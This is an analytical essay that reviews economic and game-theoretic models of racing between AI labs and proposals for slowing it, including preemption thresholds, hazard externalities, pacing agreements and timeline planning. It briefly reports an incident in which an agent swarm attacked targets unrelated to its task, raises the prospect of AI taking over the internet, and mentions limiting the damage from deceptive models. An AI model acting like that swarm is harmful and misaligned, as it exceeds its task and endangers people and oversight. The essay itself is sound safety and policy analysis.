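| Typical yearly swing in the patent's value | A company without a rival starts at | With preemption, the first company starts at | If both hold back, they start at |
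|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 240 | 126 | Not an equilibrium |
| 50% | 591 | 167 | 1,083 |

When the patent's value swings only a little, fear of a rival makes the first company start barely above the break-even value. When the swings are large, both companies can wait until the patent is worth almost twice what a company without a rival would require. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone sprints for the finish. This waiting is fragile, because starting when the patent is worth 167 is also an equilibrium if each company expects the other not to wait.

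Two labs that are very unsure what AGI will be worth might hold back in the same way while it is still years of research away. They have less reason to hold back if a lab that starts can expect to finish quickly. In Weeds's model, if research produced a breakthrough immediately, the first company would start as soon as it expected to break even. A lab that had already built an AGI system and only had to release it would be in that position.

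### How a shared disaster drops out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies this last step and adds a disaster that would hurt both sides. Tan's players are countries, but the same equations can describe two labs. Each can deploy an AGI system that is worth V if it is safe, at a cost of I. The probability that it is safe is π (a variable here, not 3.14). If the system is safe, the follower, meaning the lab that did not deploy first, gets a share S of its value and the leader gets the rest. If it is unsafe, each lab suffers a loss of D. The expected payoffs are

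leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A lab should deploy first if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels out of the comparison and leaves

(1 − S)πV − I > SπV

A lab should therefore deploy once V passes the preemption threshold:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The threshold doesn't contain D, so a disaster that is ten times worse doesn't make either lab wait any longer. A lab that only asked whether deployment was worthwhile in itself would reach a different answer. The leader's payoff is above zero only if V exceeds the break-even threshold:

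V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose that deployment costs 10, the system has a 50% chance of being safe and the follower gets nothing. The labs will deploy once the system is worth 20. But if each lab would lose 100 in a disaster, they don't break even until the system is worth 120, and if each would lose 200, they don't break even until it is worth 220. Tan calls the range between the deployment and break-even thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

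If a system is worth 50 and D is 100, the leader expects 25 − 50 − 10 = −35 and the follower expects −50. The leader therefore expects to lose by deploying, but to lose 15 more by letting the rival deploy first. If D is 200, the payoffs are −85 and −100, and the difference is still 15.

Even the break-even threshold is too low for the two labs together, because each ignores the other's loss. When D is 100, counting both losses raises the threshold from 120 to 220. Tan's calculation includes only the two players' losses, which makes sense if the players are countries that contain everyone affected. If they are companies, most of the harm would fall on other people, and the right threshold for society would be far higher.

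### Labs that trust themselves more than their rivals

So far both labs have had the same chance of deploying safely. If a lab believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, it gains something by going first even apart from the prize. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium:

D × (own chance of being safe − rival's chance of being safe)

Suppose a lab thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 45% chance. With D at 100, letting the rival go first would add 5 to the expected harm. This premium lowers the lab's preemption threshold from 20 to 10. With D at 200, the threshold falls to zero, so the lab should deploy however little the system is worth. The labs that worry most about disaster can therefore have the strongest reason to deploy early, provided they think their own system is slightly more likely to be safe than a rival's. Two competing labs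 can both believe this, although at least one of them must be wrong.

Tan argues that Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have all justified competing at the frontier partly by such a belief. But the premium can also favor waiting. A lab that gave its rival's system a 55% chance of being safe should wait until its own was worth 30. The calculation also assumes that deploying first stops a rival from deploying at all. If the rival released its riskier system a month later anyway, the first lab would not have prevented the risk from that system.

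Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, wouldn't slow the race by itself. Labs would raise their estimates of D, but D cancels out, and the accident could even make a self-confident lab hurry. The equations support this only in part, because an accident might also convince labs that their systems are less likely to be safe. If that lowered π from 0.5 to 0.25, the preemption threshold would double from 20 to 40, since a leader would be less likely to win anything.

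### Charging the leader or paying the follower

A penalty that only the leader pays doesn't cancel. If a regulator charges a lab P for deploying an unsafe system, and the follower gets no share of the prize, the preemption threshold becomes

V = (I + (1 − π)P) / π

To make a lab wait until deployment is worthwhile for both labs together, P must equal 2D. In the example, a penalty of 200 raises the threshold from 20 to 220. Nobody could collect such a penalty after a global catastrophe, so Tan proposes that labs deposit the money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

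Tan concedes that no company or country could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller penalty still helps. A penalty of 20 would double the threshold to 40. The deposit could also be smaller than Tan's formula implies, because the formula assumes a lab pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe, whereas a lab would lose the proposed deposit after any uncertified deployment. A certain loss of 100 deters a lab as much as a 50% chance of losing 200.

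The other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, which is a binding promise to distribute part of any enormous profits from AI. The follower's share has to be large. A 25% share would raise the threshold only from 20 to 40, and raising it to 220 would take a share of about 45%. At 50%, neither lab would have any reason to go first. Somebody would also have to enforce the promise when the winner was most powerful.

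Tan expects reliable monitoring of rivals to calm the race while both sides are far from AGI, because a lab that knows its rival can't deploy yet has no reason to rush. Near the end of the race, monitoring could intensify it by showing a lab that it was about to lose. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

### What changes if the rival might wait

The risk of disaster cancels out of the lab's decision only because the follower is assumed to face the same chance of ruin as the leader. That assumption holds if the rival would deploy an equally risky system at the same time, but not if the lab's restraint would lead to a later and safer deployment, or to none.

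Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence illustrates this. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy also refrains, so the follower's payoff is about zero. D then stays in the equation, and the threshold for attacking has the same form as the break-even threshold, which is 120 in the example. Tan argues that AGI is different because holding back wouldn't prevent the disaster, but that depends on what the rival does next.

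Return to the system worth 50, and suppose that another year of safety research would raise its chance of being safe from 50% to 75%. If both labs wait, each has an even chance of deploying first a year later. With D at 100 and no discounting, each lab's expected payoff from a joint delay is

0.5 × (0.75 × 50 − 10) − 0.25 × 100 = −11.25

This is much better than the −35 from deploying now. But if the rival deploys immediately, the lab that waited gets −50. Waiting is still better as long as the chance that the rival deploys immediately is below 61%.

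| Cost of the disaster to each lab | Waiting is better if the chance that the rival deploys now is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never better |
| 100 | 61% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 94% |

In this version, a worse potential disaster makes a lab more willing to wait, and if no disaster were possible, the lab would always deploy immediately. D cancels completely only if the rival is certain to deploy at once or if more research wouldn't make the system any safer. Tan's model includes a formula in which safety improves with research time, but the preemption threshold compares a leader and a follower at a single moment, after the research time has passed.

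The model also omits the value of waiting to learn more before building, which was 45 in the earlier build-out example. Tan leaves valuing that option to future research. The value of AGI varies randomly in the model, as in real-options models, but this variation doesn't affect either threshold. The paper's claim that waiting is worth almost nothing is therefore an assumption about how the rival will behave, and it doesn't follow from uncertainty about AGI.

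The model has only two labs. Tan expects the cancellation to hold with more, since the disaster would still harm them all equally. But the preemption threshold also depends on the leader and the follower ending up with equal payoffs, which Fudenberg and Tirole found isn't generally true with more than two players. With at least three companies at the frontier, the exact threshold is doubtful, even if the basic incentive to deploy early remains.

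### When restraint can last

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result by starting at an earlier point. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate and give less attention to risk. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both also lose c, which represents the harm from misaligned AI, misuse or war. If only one country accelerates, the other still succeeds first with probability x, which is less than one half.

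A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium if

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The right-hand side is the extra prize that a country can expect from accelerating. If first place is worth 100, second place nothing and x is 0.2, it comes to 30. With c at 40, each country faces these expected payoffs:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
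|---|---|---|
| **Be cautious** | 50 | −20 |
| **Accelerate** | 40 | 10 |

Each country does best by matching its rival, so there are two equilibria, one where both are cautious and one where both accelerate. Both countries prefer the cautious one by 40. If c were only 20, each country would do better by accelerating whatever its rival did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if both were cautious.

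Tan's cancellation appears in the right-hand column. Both entries there include the loss of 40, so changing c would leave the gap of 30 unchanged. The two papers therefore agree about how to respond to a rival that is already accelerating. But Tan argues that the race is already under way and so takes the rival's acceleration as given, while Abraham and colleagues let each side's choice depend on what it expects the other to do.

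Tan's assumption fits a lab that will learn of its rival's decision too late to respond, but it fits less well if labs can watch each other for months and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that companies that can do this can restrain each other if the danger is high enough. They also note that Amodei called in September 2026 for pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported the idea. Public support is easy to give, but it is what one would expect from people who would slow down if they could trust the others to do the same.

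Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this kind of situation a trust dilemma. How likely a disaster has to be before mutual restraint can last depends on how bad it would be. In the simple model of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a side whose rival has paused should also pause if

probability of disaster > W / (W + D)

where W is the value of winning and D the cost of disaster. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough. Satisfying this condition doesn't make restraint happen, since each side still has to be confident that the other isn't building in secret.

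Beliefs about when AGI will arrive also matter. In a longer version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, countries choose again each round until one develops AGI, and earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. If mutual restraint earns more than mutual acceleration, the wish to keep those returns can sustain restraint even when c is too small to do so alone. This works only if AGI is unlikely in any given round, because countries that expect it in the next round have little future cooperation to lose.

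### The beliefs that Tan's result needs

Expecting AI to pay either enormously or hardly at all does not by itself give a lab a reason to deploy a dangerous system early. Tan's result also requires the lab to believe that second place is nearly worthless and that a disaster would hit everyone, including labs that held back.

Today's market offers little evidence for the first belief. OpenAI and Anthropic sell competing models, and both have large revenues. If the follower in Tan's example could expect 40% of the value, the preemption threshold would rise from 20 to 100. Tan replies that AGI would be unlike earlier products, because its owner could use it to speed up research and gain a lasting military lead. A lab that expects this could fear coming second even though a second-place lab can earn large revenues today.

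Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also find that the size of the winner's advantage matters in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They model two states, which may differ in strength, and compare racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, to a complete pause. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less harmful a catastrophe has to be for a joint pause to be stable. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable also favours a pause, much as large swings in value favour delay in Weeds's model. Racing is most likely when the two states are almost level. If one is well ahead, it may choose to pause while the other races to catch up.

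The second belief, that ruin would be shared, distinguishes a catastrophe from a commercial failure. Suppose the bad outcome in Tan's example were a failed product that made the leader lose another 80 and the follower lose nothing. The leader would then wait until the system was worth (10 + 0.5 × 80) / 0.5 = 100. Under Tan's assumptions, a lab is more careful about a loss of 80 that only it would bear than about a shared disaster of any size.

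A model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly treats risk as private. Two companies each develop AI either safely or unsafely throughout, and a disaster wipes out only the unsafe company's gains. Against a safe rival, a company earns 59 by staying safe, or 121.6 by being unsafe if it avoids disaster. Both companies staying safe is therefore an equilibrium once the chance of disaster passes about 51.5%. Above about 92%, it is the only equilibrium, because a company would then choose safety even against an unsafe rival.

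## What sets the speed of the race

A lab has to decide how fast to develop a powerful system long before it can deploy one. Faster development improves its chance of beating its rivals but leaves safety researchers less time to prepare for each new model.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the first formal model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and picks a level of caution between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI would be safe. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. If the teams know each other's skill, and each dislikes a rival's victory as much as a disaster, the leader's caution equals its lead in skill over the next team. A lead of 0.3 then means a 70% chance of disaster, and two evenly matched teams take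 no care. The danger can grow with the number of teams, the hostility between them and how much they know about each other.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn also study the number of competitors in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). They assume the industry's total resources are fixed and find that a larger share goes to speed when more developers divide them. Gan tries to work out how large such effects could be in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

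### What a month of delay is worth

Gan models the "takeoff period" between the first AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the lab chooses how to split the rest. At the end of the period, one lab wins a commercial prize, and every lab keeps a business that has some value even if it loses. A catastrophe, which here means losing control of a misaligned AI, would destroy the value of the prize and of every lab's business.

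Slowing down has two opposite effects on the danger. It gives safety researchers more time before each stronger model arrives, and a year of their work removes almost two-thirds of the hazard of every later model. But the labs also spend more months running models that are already dangerous. With the baseline numbers, the first effect is larger, so a month of delay makes catastrophe less likely.

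The model measures danger by adding up the monthly hazard rates. A total of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 1.39 gives a probability of 75%. Subtracting 0.083 (8.3 percentage points) from that total would lower the probability to about 73%.

A lab compares the hazard that a month's delay would remove with what it would gain by arriving a month earlier:

gain per month = r + κ(N − 1)π / N

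Here r is the discount rate (0.25% a month), N is the number of labs (three), and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain (one half in the baseline). Tan used π for something else. The contest sensitivity, κ, is how much each month of lead improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. At the baseline value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by about 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win 55% of the time instead of a third.

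The gain therefore comes to 0.25% + 2.5% = 2.75% a month. Suppose that a month's delay by all three labs would remove 6% of hazard. If only one lab delays, it removes a third of that, or 2%. This is less than 2.75%, so the lab doesn't delay. Its delay would also have made the other two labs 2% safer, but it has no reason to count that. This ignored part is the hazard externality. A lab will accept the month only if a delay by the whole industry would remove at least three times 2.75%:

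hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Baseline, % a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |
| Total for a racing lab | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3 |

A rule that set one pace for every lab would have a hurdle of only 0.25%, because it would remove hazard from all three labs at once and no lab would lose ground to another. Labs acting together would therefore accept a delay that removes one thirty-third as much hazard as a racing lab would require.

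### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In the baseline, each month of delay removes more hazard the faster the labs are going. Racing labs therefore speed up until a month is worth 8.3%, while labs under a common rule stop speeding up when it is worth 0.25%. The results are far apart:

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
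| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, contest twice as decisive | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Even at 0.06%, the labs still reach the end because their computing power doubles every six months, which would multiply it almost 3,000-fold over 69 months. Todd's estimate for the years after 2028 is much lower, at about 50% growth a year, and labs that had nearly stopped building stronger models might buy fewer chips.

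69 months is not necessarily the ideal pace, because the common rule maximises only what the labs stand to gain. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which is a reason to go slower, and what customers lose by waiting for better models, which is a reason to go faster. The labs in the model also don't count the money they would earn from customers along the way.

The run with a one-year limit is more realistic, because a group of American labs would also worry about China. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. Within that limit, the common rule removes 28 of the 75 percentage points, which is a large improvement but still leaves nearly even odds of catastrophe.

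Adding a lab raises the hurdle from 5.0% with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, because each lab has one more rival to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the danger. These figures assume that three labs working at a given pace are no more dangerous in total than two. If each lab added its own full amount of danger, each might slow down as others joined. The total danger still rises with every added lab, up to five, the most that Gan tried.

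### What went into the result

Four of the baseline's inputs, including the 18 months and the 75%, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and are judgments by people who think AI is very dangerous. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then chose the contest sensitivity that would make them do so. At that speed, a month of delay is worth 8.3%. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 percentage points of that, so Gan's choice of sensitivity makes the contest account for the remaining 7.5.

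The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether it is that strong. The assumed speed fixes only κ times π, so a smaller prize with a more decisive lead would fit equally well. If the prize made up a quarter of the total instead of half, a one-year lead would have to multiply a lab's odds by about six. Labs may also hurry for reasons the model omits, such as national rivalry or the belief that their own systems are safer than anyone else's.

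The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If Gan removes the contest first, so that speed no longer affects who wins, the chance falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of that reduction. If each lab instead first counts all the hazard its own research adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only the remaining 39% of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that bears a third of the danger needs three times as much hazard reduction to give up any private gain, including its chance at the prize.

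The contest explains less of the gap when the danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and the average over both orders is 44%. Below about 12%, the labs would go faster than the assumed speed even with no prize at stake, because a month of delay would remove too little hazard to be worth the wait. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5–10% for such outcomes, though those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff. For people with such low estimates, the model gives little support to the idea that commercial rivalry is the main problem.

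The model also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, because no value of contest sensitivity then makes half of computing power the best choice. If the sensitivity stays at 0.075, labs facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff put everything they can into capability research. The AI Futures Project's own median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, so some fall below this threshold.

### Safety spending, lone restraint and open research

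In Gan's results, requiring more safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, but much less than it would alongside a common rule on speed. When Gan raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs responded by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety spending would lower it to 4%.

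Labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of research taught researchers 25% more and no lab changed pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But safer AI systems give a lab less reason to hold back, so the labs speed up and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the simulated improvements in safety research, faster racing cancelled about a quarter to a third of the gain, so the research remains well worth doing in this model.

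If only one lab slows down, the risk falls by less than that lab's share of the industry might suggest. If one of the three labs dropped to the coordinated pace of 0.06%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from a common rule. Its rivals would slow from a pace of 50% to 35%, because each would have better prospects to protect. But if the prize were smaller compared with what every lab keeps anyway, rivals could respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

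In the model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. No lab could get ahead, so working faster would not help it win the prize. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, so each would bear the full danger of its own work. In practice, a lab that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and labs would keep their most valuable findings private. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, and the model leaves out the danger of deliberate misuse.

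### When labs can respond to each other

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a pace once and keeps it. Real labs can speed up when a rival does, which gives each lab a reason not to speed up first. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, but more slowly than a company can advance by racing. There is no danger until the more advanced company passes the level that safety research can handle. Beyond that level, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

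If the hazard above the safe level is constant, two cutoffs separate the possible outcomes:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

Here α is how much a company's profits grow with each unit of its own capability, β is how much they shrink with each unit of its rival's, and g is the speed of safety progress relative to racing. If racing adds one unit a year, α is 20%, β is 15%, and safety progresses half as fast as racing (g = 0.5), the lower cutoff is 0.5 × (20% − 15%) = 2.5% a year and the upper cutoff is 0.5 × 20% = 10% a year.

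| Yearly hazard above the safe level | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | The companies race |
| 2.5% to 10% | Racing and pacing can both last, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Pacing can last, but always racing cannot |

Below the lower cutoff, the companies wouldn't want to pace even if they could trust each other. Their profits grow 2.5 percentage points faster each year when both race than when both pace, and the danger is too small to outweigh that. Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never slows down. It gives up 10% growth in profits but, until the rival catches up, avoids a larger chance of losing everything.

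In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger deters companies because the leader sets the level of danger for both, so its pause makes both safe at least temporarily. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down removes only its own third of the danger, so fear slows it less. In Tan's model, holding back makes a lab no safer, so the loss from a disaster cancels out of its decision. The models reach different conclusions mostly because they differ in how much safer a lab can make itself by holding back.

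Companies might not slow down even when AI is very dangerous. If capabilities are already far above the safe level, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth during which disaster can still happen. The leader then prefers to keep racing. An agreement to slow down is therefore easier to sustain if the companies make it early.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If safety moved at 80% of racing speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 1% and 4% a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can stay perfectly safe by keeping below a known line, and they give up less by doing so when the line moves faster. In Gan's model, better safety research instead makes labs speed up, because no pace is perfectly safe and better research leaves less danger for a slowdown to remove. Real labs don't know where a safe line would be, or whether one exists,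 so Gan's description of safety is more believable. But Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic in letting companies react.

Restraint also depends on how soon rivals can see each other's progress. A lab can use a new model internally for months before releasing it. If a company's progress becomes visible only after a fixed delay, the company can race in secret, build a lead and keep part of the benefit even after its rival finds out and starts racing too. In the example, with a 10% discount rate and a hazard of 3% a year, pacing can last only if secret progress becomes visible within about 11 months. With a hazard of 5% a year, the delay could be almost five years. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long the delay is, though racing also remains possible whenever progress is hidden.

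Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about rivals could make a race more dangerous, because a leading team that knows the exact size of its lead takes only as much care as it can without falling behind. In their model each team chooses only once, so no team can use what it knows to respond when a rival breaks a promise.

### What two-outcome beliefs do to the pace

Under Gan's hurdle, a lab's speed depends partly on how much better it is to win than to lose. A lab that expects to keep a good business in second place has a small π, while a lab that faces "AGI or bust", as Siegler described OpenAI, has a π near 1. With the other numbers unchanged:

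| Prize as a share of all that labs stand to gain | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.5 | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 12 | 95% | 81% |

The belief that a short lead will settle the contest also raises the hurdle, because it raises κ. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly often hold both beliefs, and each one raises the hurdle further.

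The chance that AI will disappoint commercially should have little effect on how fast a lab races. If AI disappoints, there is no prize to win and no superhuman system to lose control of, so the lab's speed hardly matters. The lab should therefore choose its pace for the case in which AI works. By this reasoning, a lab that gives AI a 30% chance of success should race about as hard as one that gives it a 90% chance, unless it has trouble paying for the research.

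By contrast, believing that AI is more dangerous usually slows labs down. If labs came to think that every model was 37% more hazardous, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would rise from 75% to 85%. A month of delay at the old pace would then be worth about 11%, more than the hurdle of 8.3%, so they would slow down.

That holds only if they also believe the extra time helps. If labs learned a quarter less from each month of safety research than in the baseline, racing labs would put 95% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 89%. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even labs under a common rule would have no reason to slow down. Someone who thinks AI will either be fine or kill everyone, whatever researchers do, therefore has no more reason for restraint than someone who sees no danger.

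Two-peaked beliefs about danger can also weaken the case for delay. Suppose one industry puts the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 37.5%, while another gives even odds to 75% and zero. Both have a 62.5% chance of survival. A month's delay by every lab would raise it to 64.3% in the first industry but only to 63.6% in the second, where the delay is unnecessary if the danger is zero and catastrophe remains likely if it is 75%. Both industries would race anyway with the baseline contest, but with a much weaker one, the difference could decide whether they slowed down.

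In Fudenberg and Koh's model, commercial optimism can encourage either racing or an agreement to pace. Larger profits from better AI raise α, which raises both cutoffs, so labs race at higher levels of danger. But if more of those profits come at the rival's expense, β rises and the lower cutoff falls. Racing then earns the two companies less in total, so they have less to lose by agreeing to pace. Fierce competition for customers can therefore make an agreement more attractive, while in Gan's model, where no agreement can form, it only makes labs move faster.

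Pacing can be very expensive during a boom. In the example above, racing companies' profits grew by 5% a year, but Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year at the start of 2026. If racing could sustain growth like that, the lower cutoff would be about 115% a year, which corresponds to a two-in-three chance of disaster within a year. The true cutoff must be far lower, because no company can grow that fast for long and revenue isn't profit. Still, a lab in a boom may accept dangers that would deter an older company with the same rival.

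### The call to pace the frontier

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two main reasons for the September call to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6–12 months, and thought that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

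The plan has three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Each step plays a different role in the models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest putting evaluators inside labs because they could reveal secret progress sooner, which makes pacing easier to sustain. Limits shared by all the companies would come closest to Gan's common rule and would account for most of the slowdown. Without international agreements, the domestic slowdown could last only as long as the lead over foreign labs.

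Whether a year or two is enough depends on how much safety researchers can learn in that time. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the chance of an existential catastrophe at, for example, 1% per company per month. Gan's companion paper calculates that, without further safety research, the final model of the takeoff would be about 57 times as dangerous as a similar cap allows. Safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times, which would take at least 17 months at the assumed rate of learning, even if researchers had all the computing power. A lab that could delay by at most a year would have 30 months in total. If safety research were only half as productive as assumed, no plan could meet both the cap and the 30-month deadline.

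The AI Futures Project's other options are easier to check than a cap on risk. They include a pause, a rule that labs do their research with models at least nine months old, and a rule that labs use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and at least 25% for published safety research. The last rule would leave at most 5% for capability research. In Gan's racing model, holding every lab to that 5% limit lowers the chance of catastrophe to 40%, even without the extra safety research. If only one lab accepted the limit, the chance would be 65%.

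In November, Amodei proposed putting speed limits into law, alongside risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

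In the baseline contest with three evenly matched labs, a six-week delay would lower a lab's chance of winning slightly, from 33% to about 31%. It would also make the industry only a little safer, since the other labs can continue. The delay may be more valuable as a signal, because a lab that gives up some of its chance of winning is more believable than one that just praises the idea of delaying.

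Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Whether a slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead depends on how it is done. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader pauses while the follower catches up, and so gives up its advantage. A common limit would slow everyone equally and leave the leader in front. Even a rival that thinks the danger is real has good reason to ask which kind of slowdown it is agreeing to.

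### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check its controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as instructions to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

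The accord doesn't mention how fast labs may develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because a lab that speeds up still gains as much as before. It could make the race safer if audits led labs to do more safety research. The simulation in which every lab raises its safety share to 25% suggests that even a fivefold increase would leave the chance of catastrophe above 50%. Turning the same promises into law would make them harder to break, but labs would still choose their own speed.

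This may underestimate the accord, because audits could also show labs what their rivals are doing. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, and a lab that can't see a rival's audit can't use it to decide whether to speed up. Amodei sees the accord as support for steps similar to embedded evaluators. Those steps would sustain pacing only if auditors reported how fast a lab's internal models were improving, and did so quickly enough for other labs to respond.

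The regular meetings could help labs agree on a pace, but competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Under American guidance, regulators judge joint work on standards case by case, according to its effects on competition. Gan thinks regulators could treat limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output. Until they do, the companies take a greater legal risk when they discuss when to build their next models than when they discuss how to test them.

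## Planning for early and late arrival

A slowdown of a year or two would help only with safety research that can finish in that time. The best research for labs and their funders to begin therefore depends on when advanced AI will arrive. If they expect it either very soon or much later, planning around an average date can mislead them badly.

### Too late half the time

Suppose advanced AI will arrive in either 2 years or 15, with equal odds. A safety programme that takes five years will finish either three years late or ten years early. A planner who used only the average arrival time, 8.5 years, would expect it to finish three and a half years early.

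A planner should instead look at each possible arrival date separately. The programme helps only if it has finished by then, so

value = sum, over all dates after it finishes, of (probability that AI arrives then × good the programme would do)

Suppose a finished programme would prevent harm worth 200 if AI arrives early, when the world is least prepared, and 100 if it arrives late. The five-year programme misses the early date, so its expected value is 0.5 × 100 = 50. A two-year version that worked equally well would be ready by either date, so its expected value would be 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150. The planner should therefore prefer a two-year version as long as it is more than a third as effective as the five-year one.

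Shortening the programme from five years to three would gain nothing, because it would still miss the early date and would be ready for the late one anyway. If the arrival date had a single broad peak, every month saved would help a little. Slowdowns can also have no benefit unless they are long enough. Delaying the early arrival by two years would still leave too little time for the five-year programme, but a three-year delay would triple the programme's value.

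Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies similar reasoning to writing a book. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have much influence, and he sees a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world before then. That reduces the book's expected value by about a fifth. Lifland and colleagues, who expect advanced AI much sooner, would have to discount it far more.

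### The case for betting on an early date

Marius Hobbhahn (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, asks in *What's the short timeline plan* what a lab should do if it expects AGI by 2027 and refuses to delay by more than three months. Hobbhahn assumes that nobody will make a major breakthrough in alignment or stop racing. The plan prioritises measures that labs could adopt quickly: keeping models' written reasoning readable, monitoring what models do, limiting the damage that a deceptive model could cause, and protecting models from theft. It ranks fundamental research lower because Hobbhahn considers it "too risky of a bet" with two or three years left.

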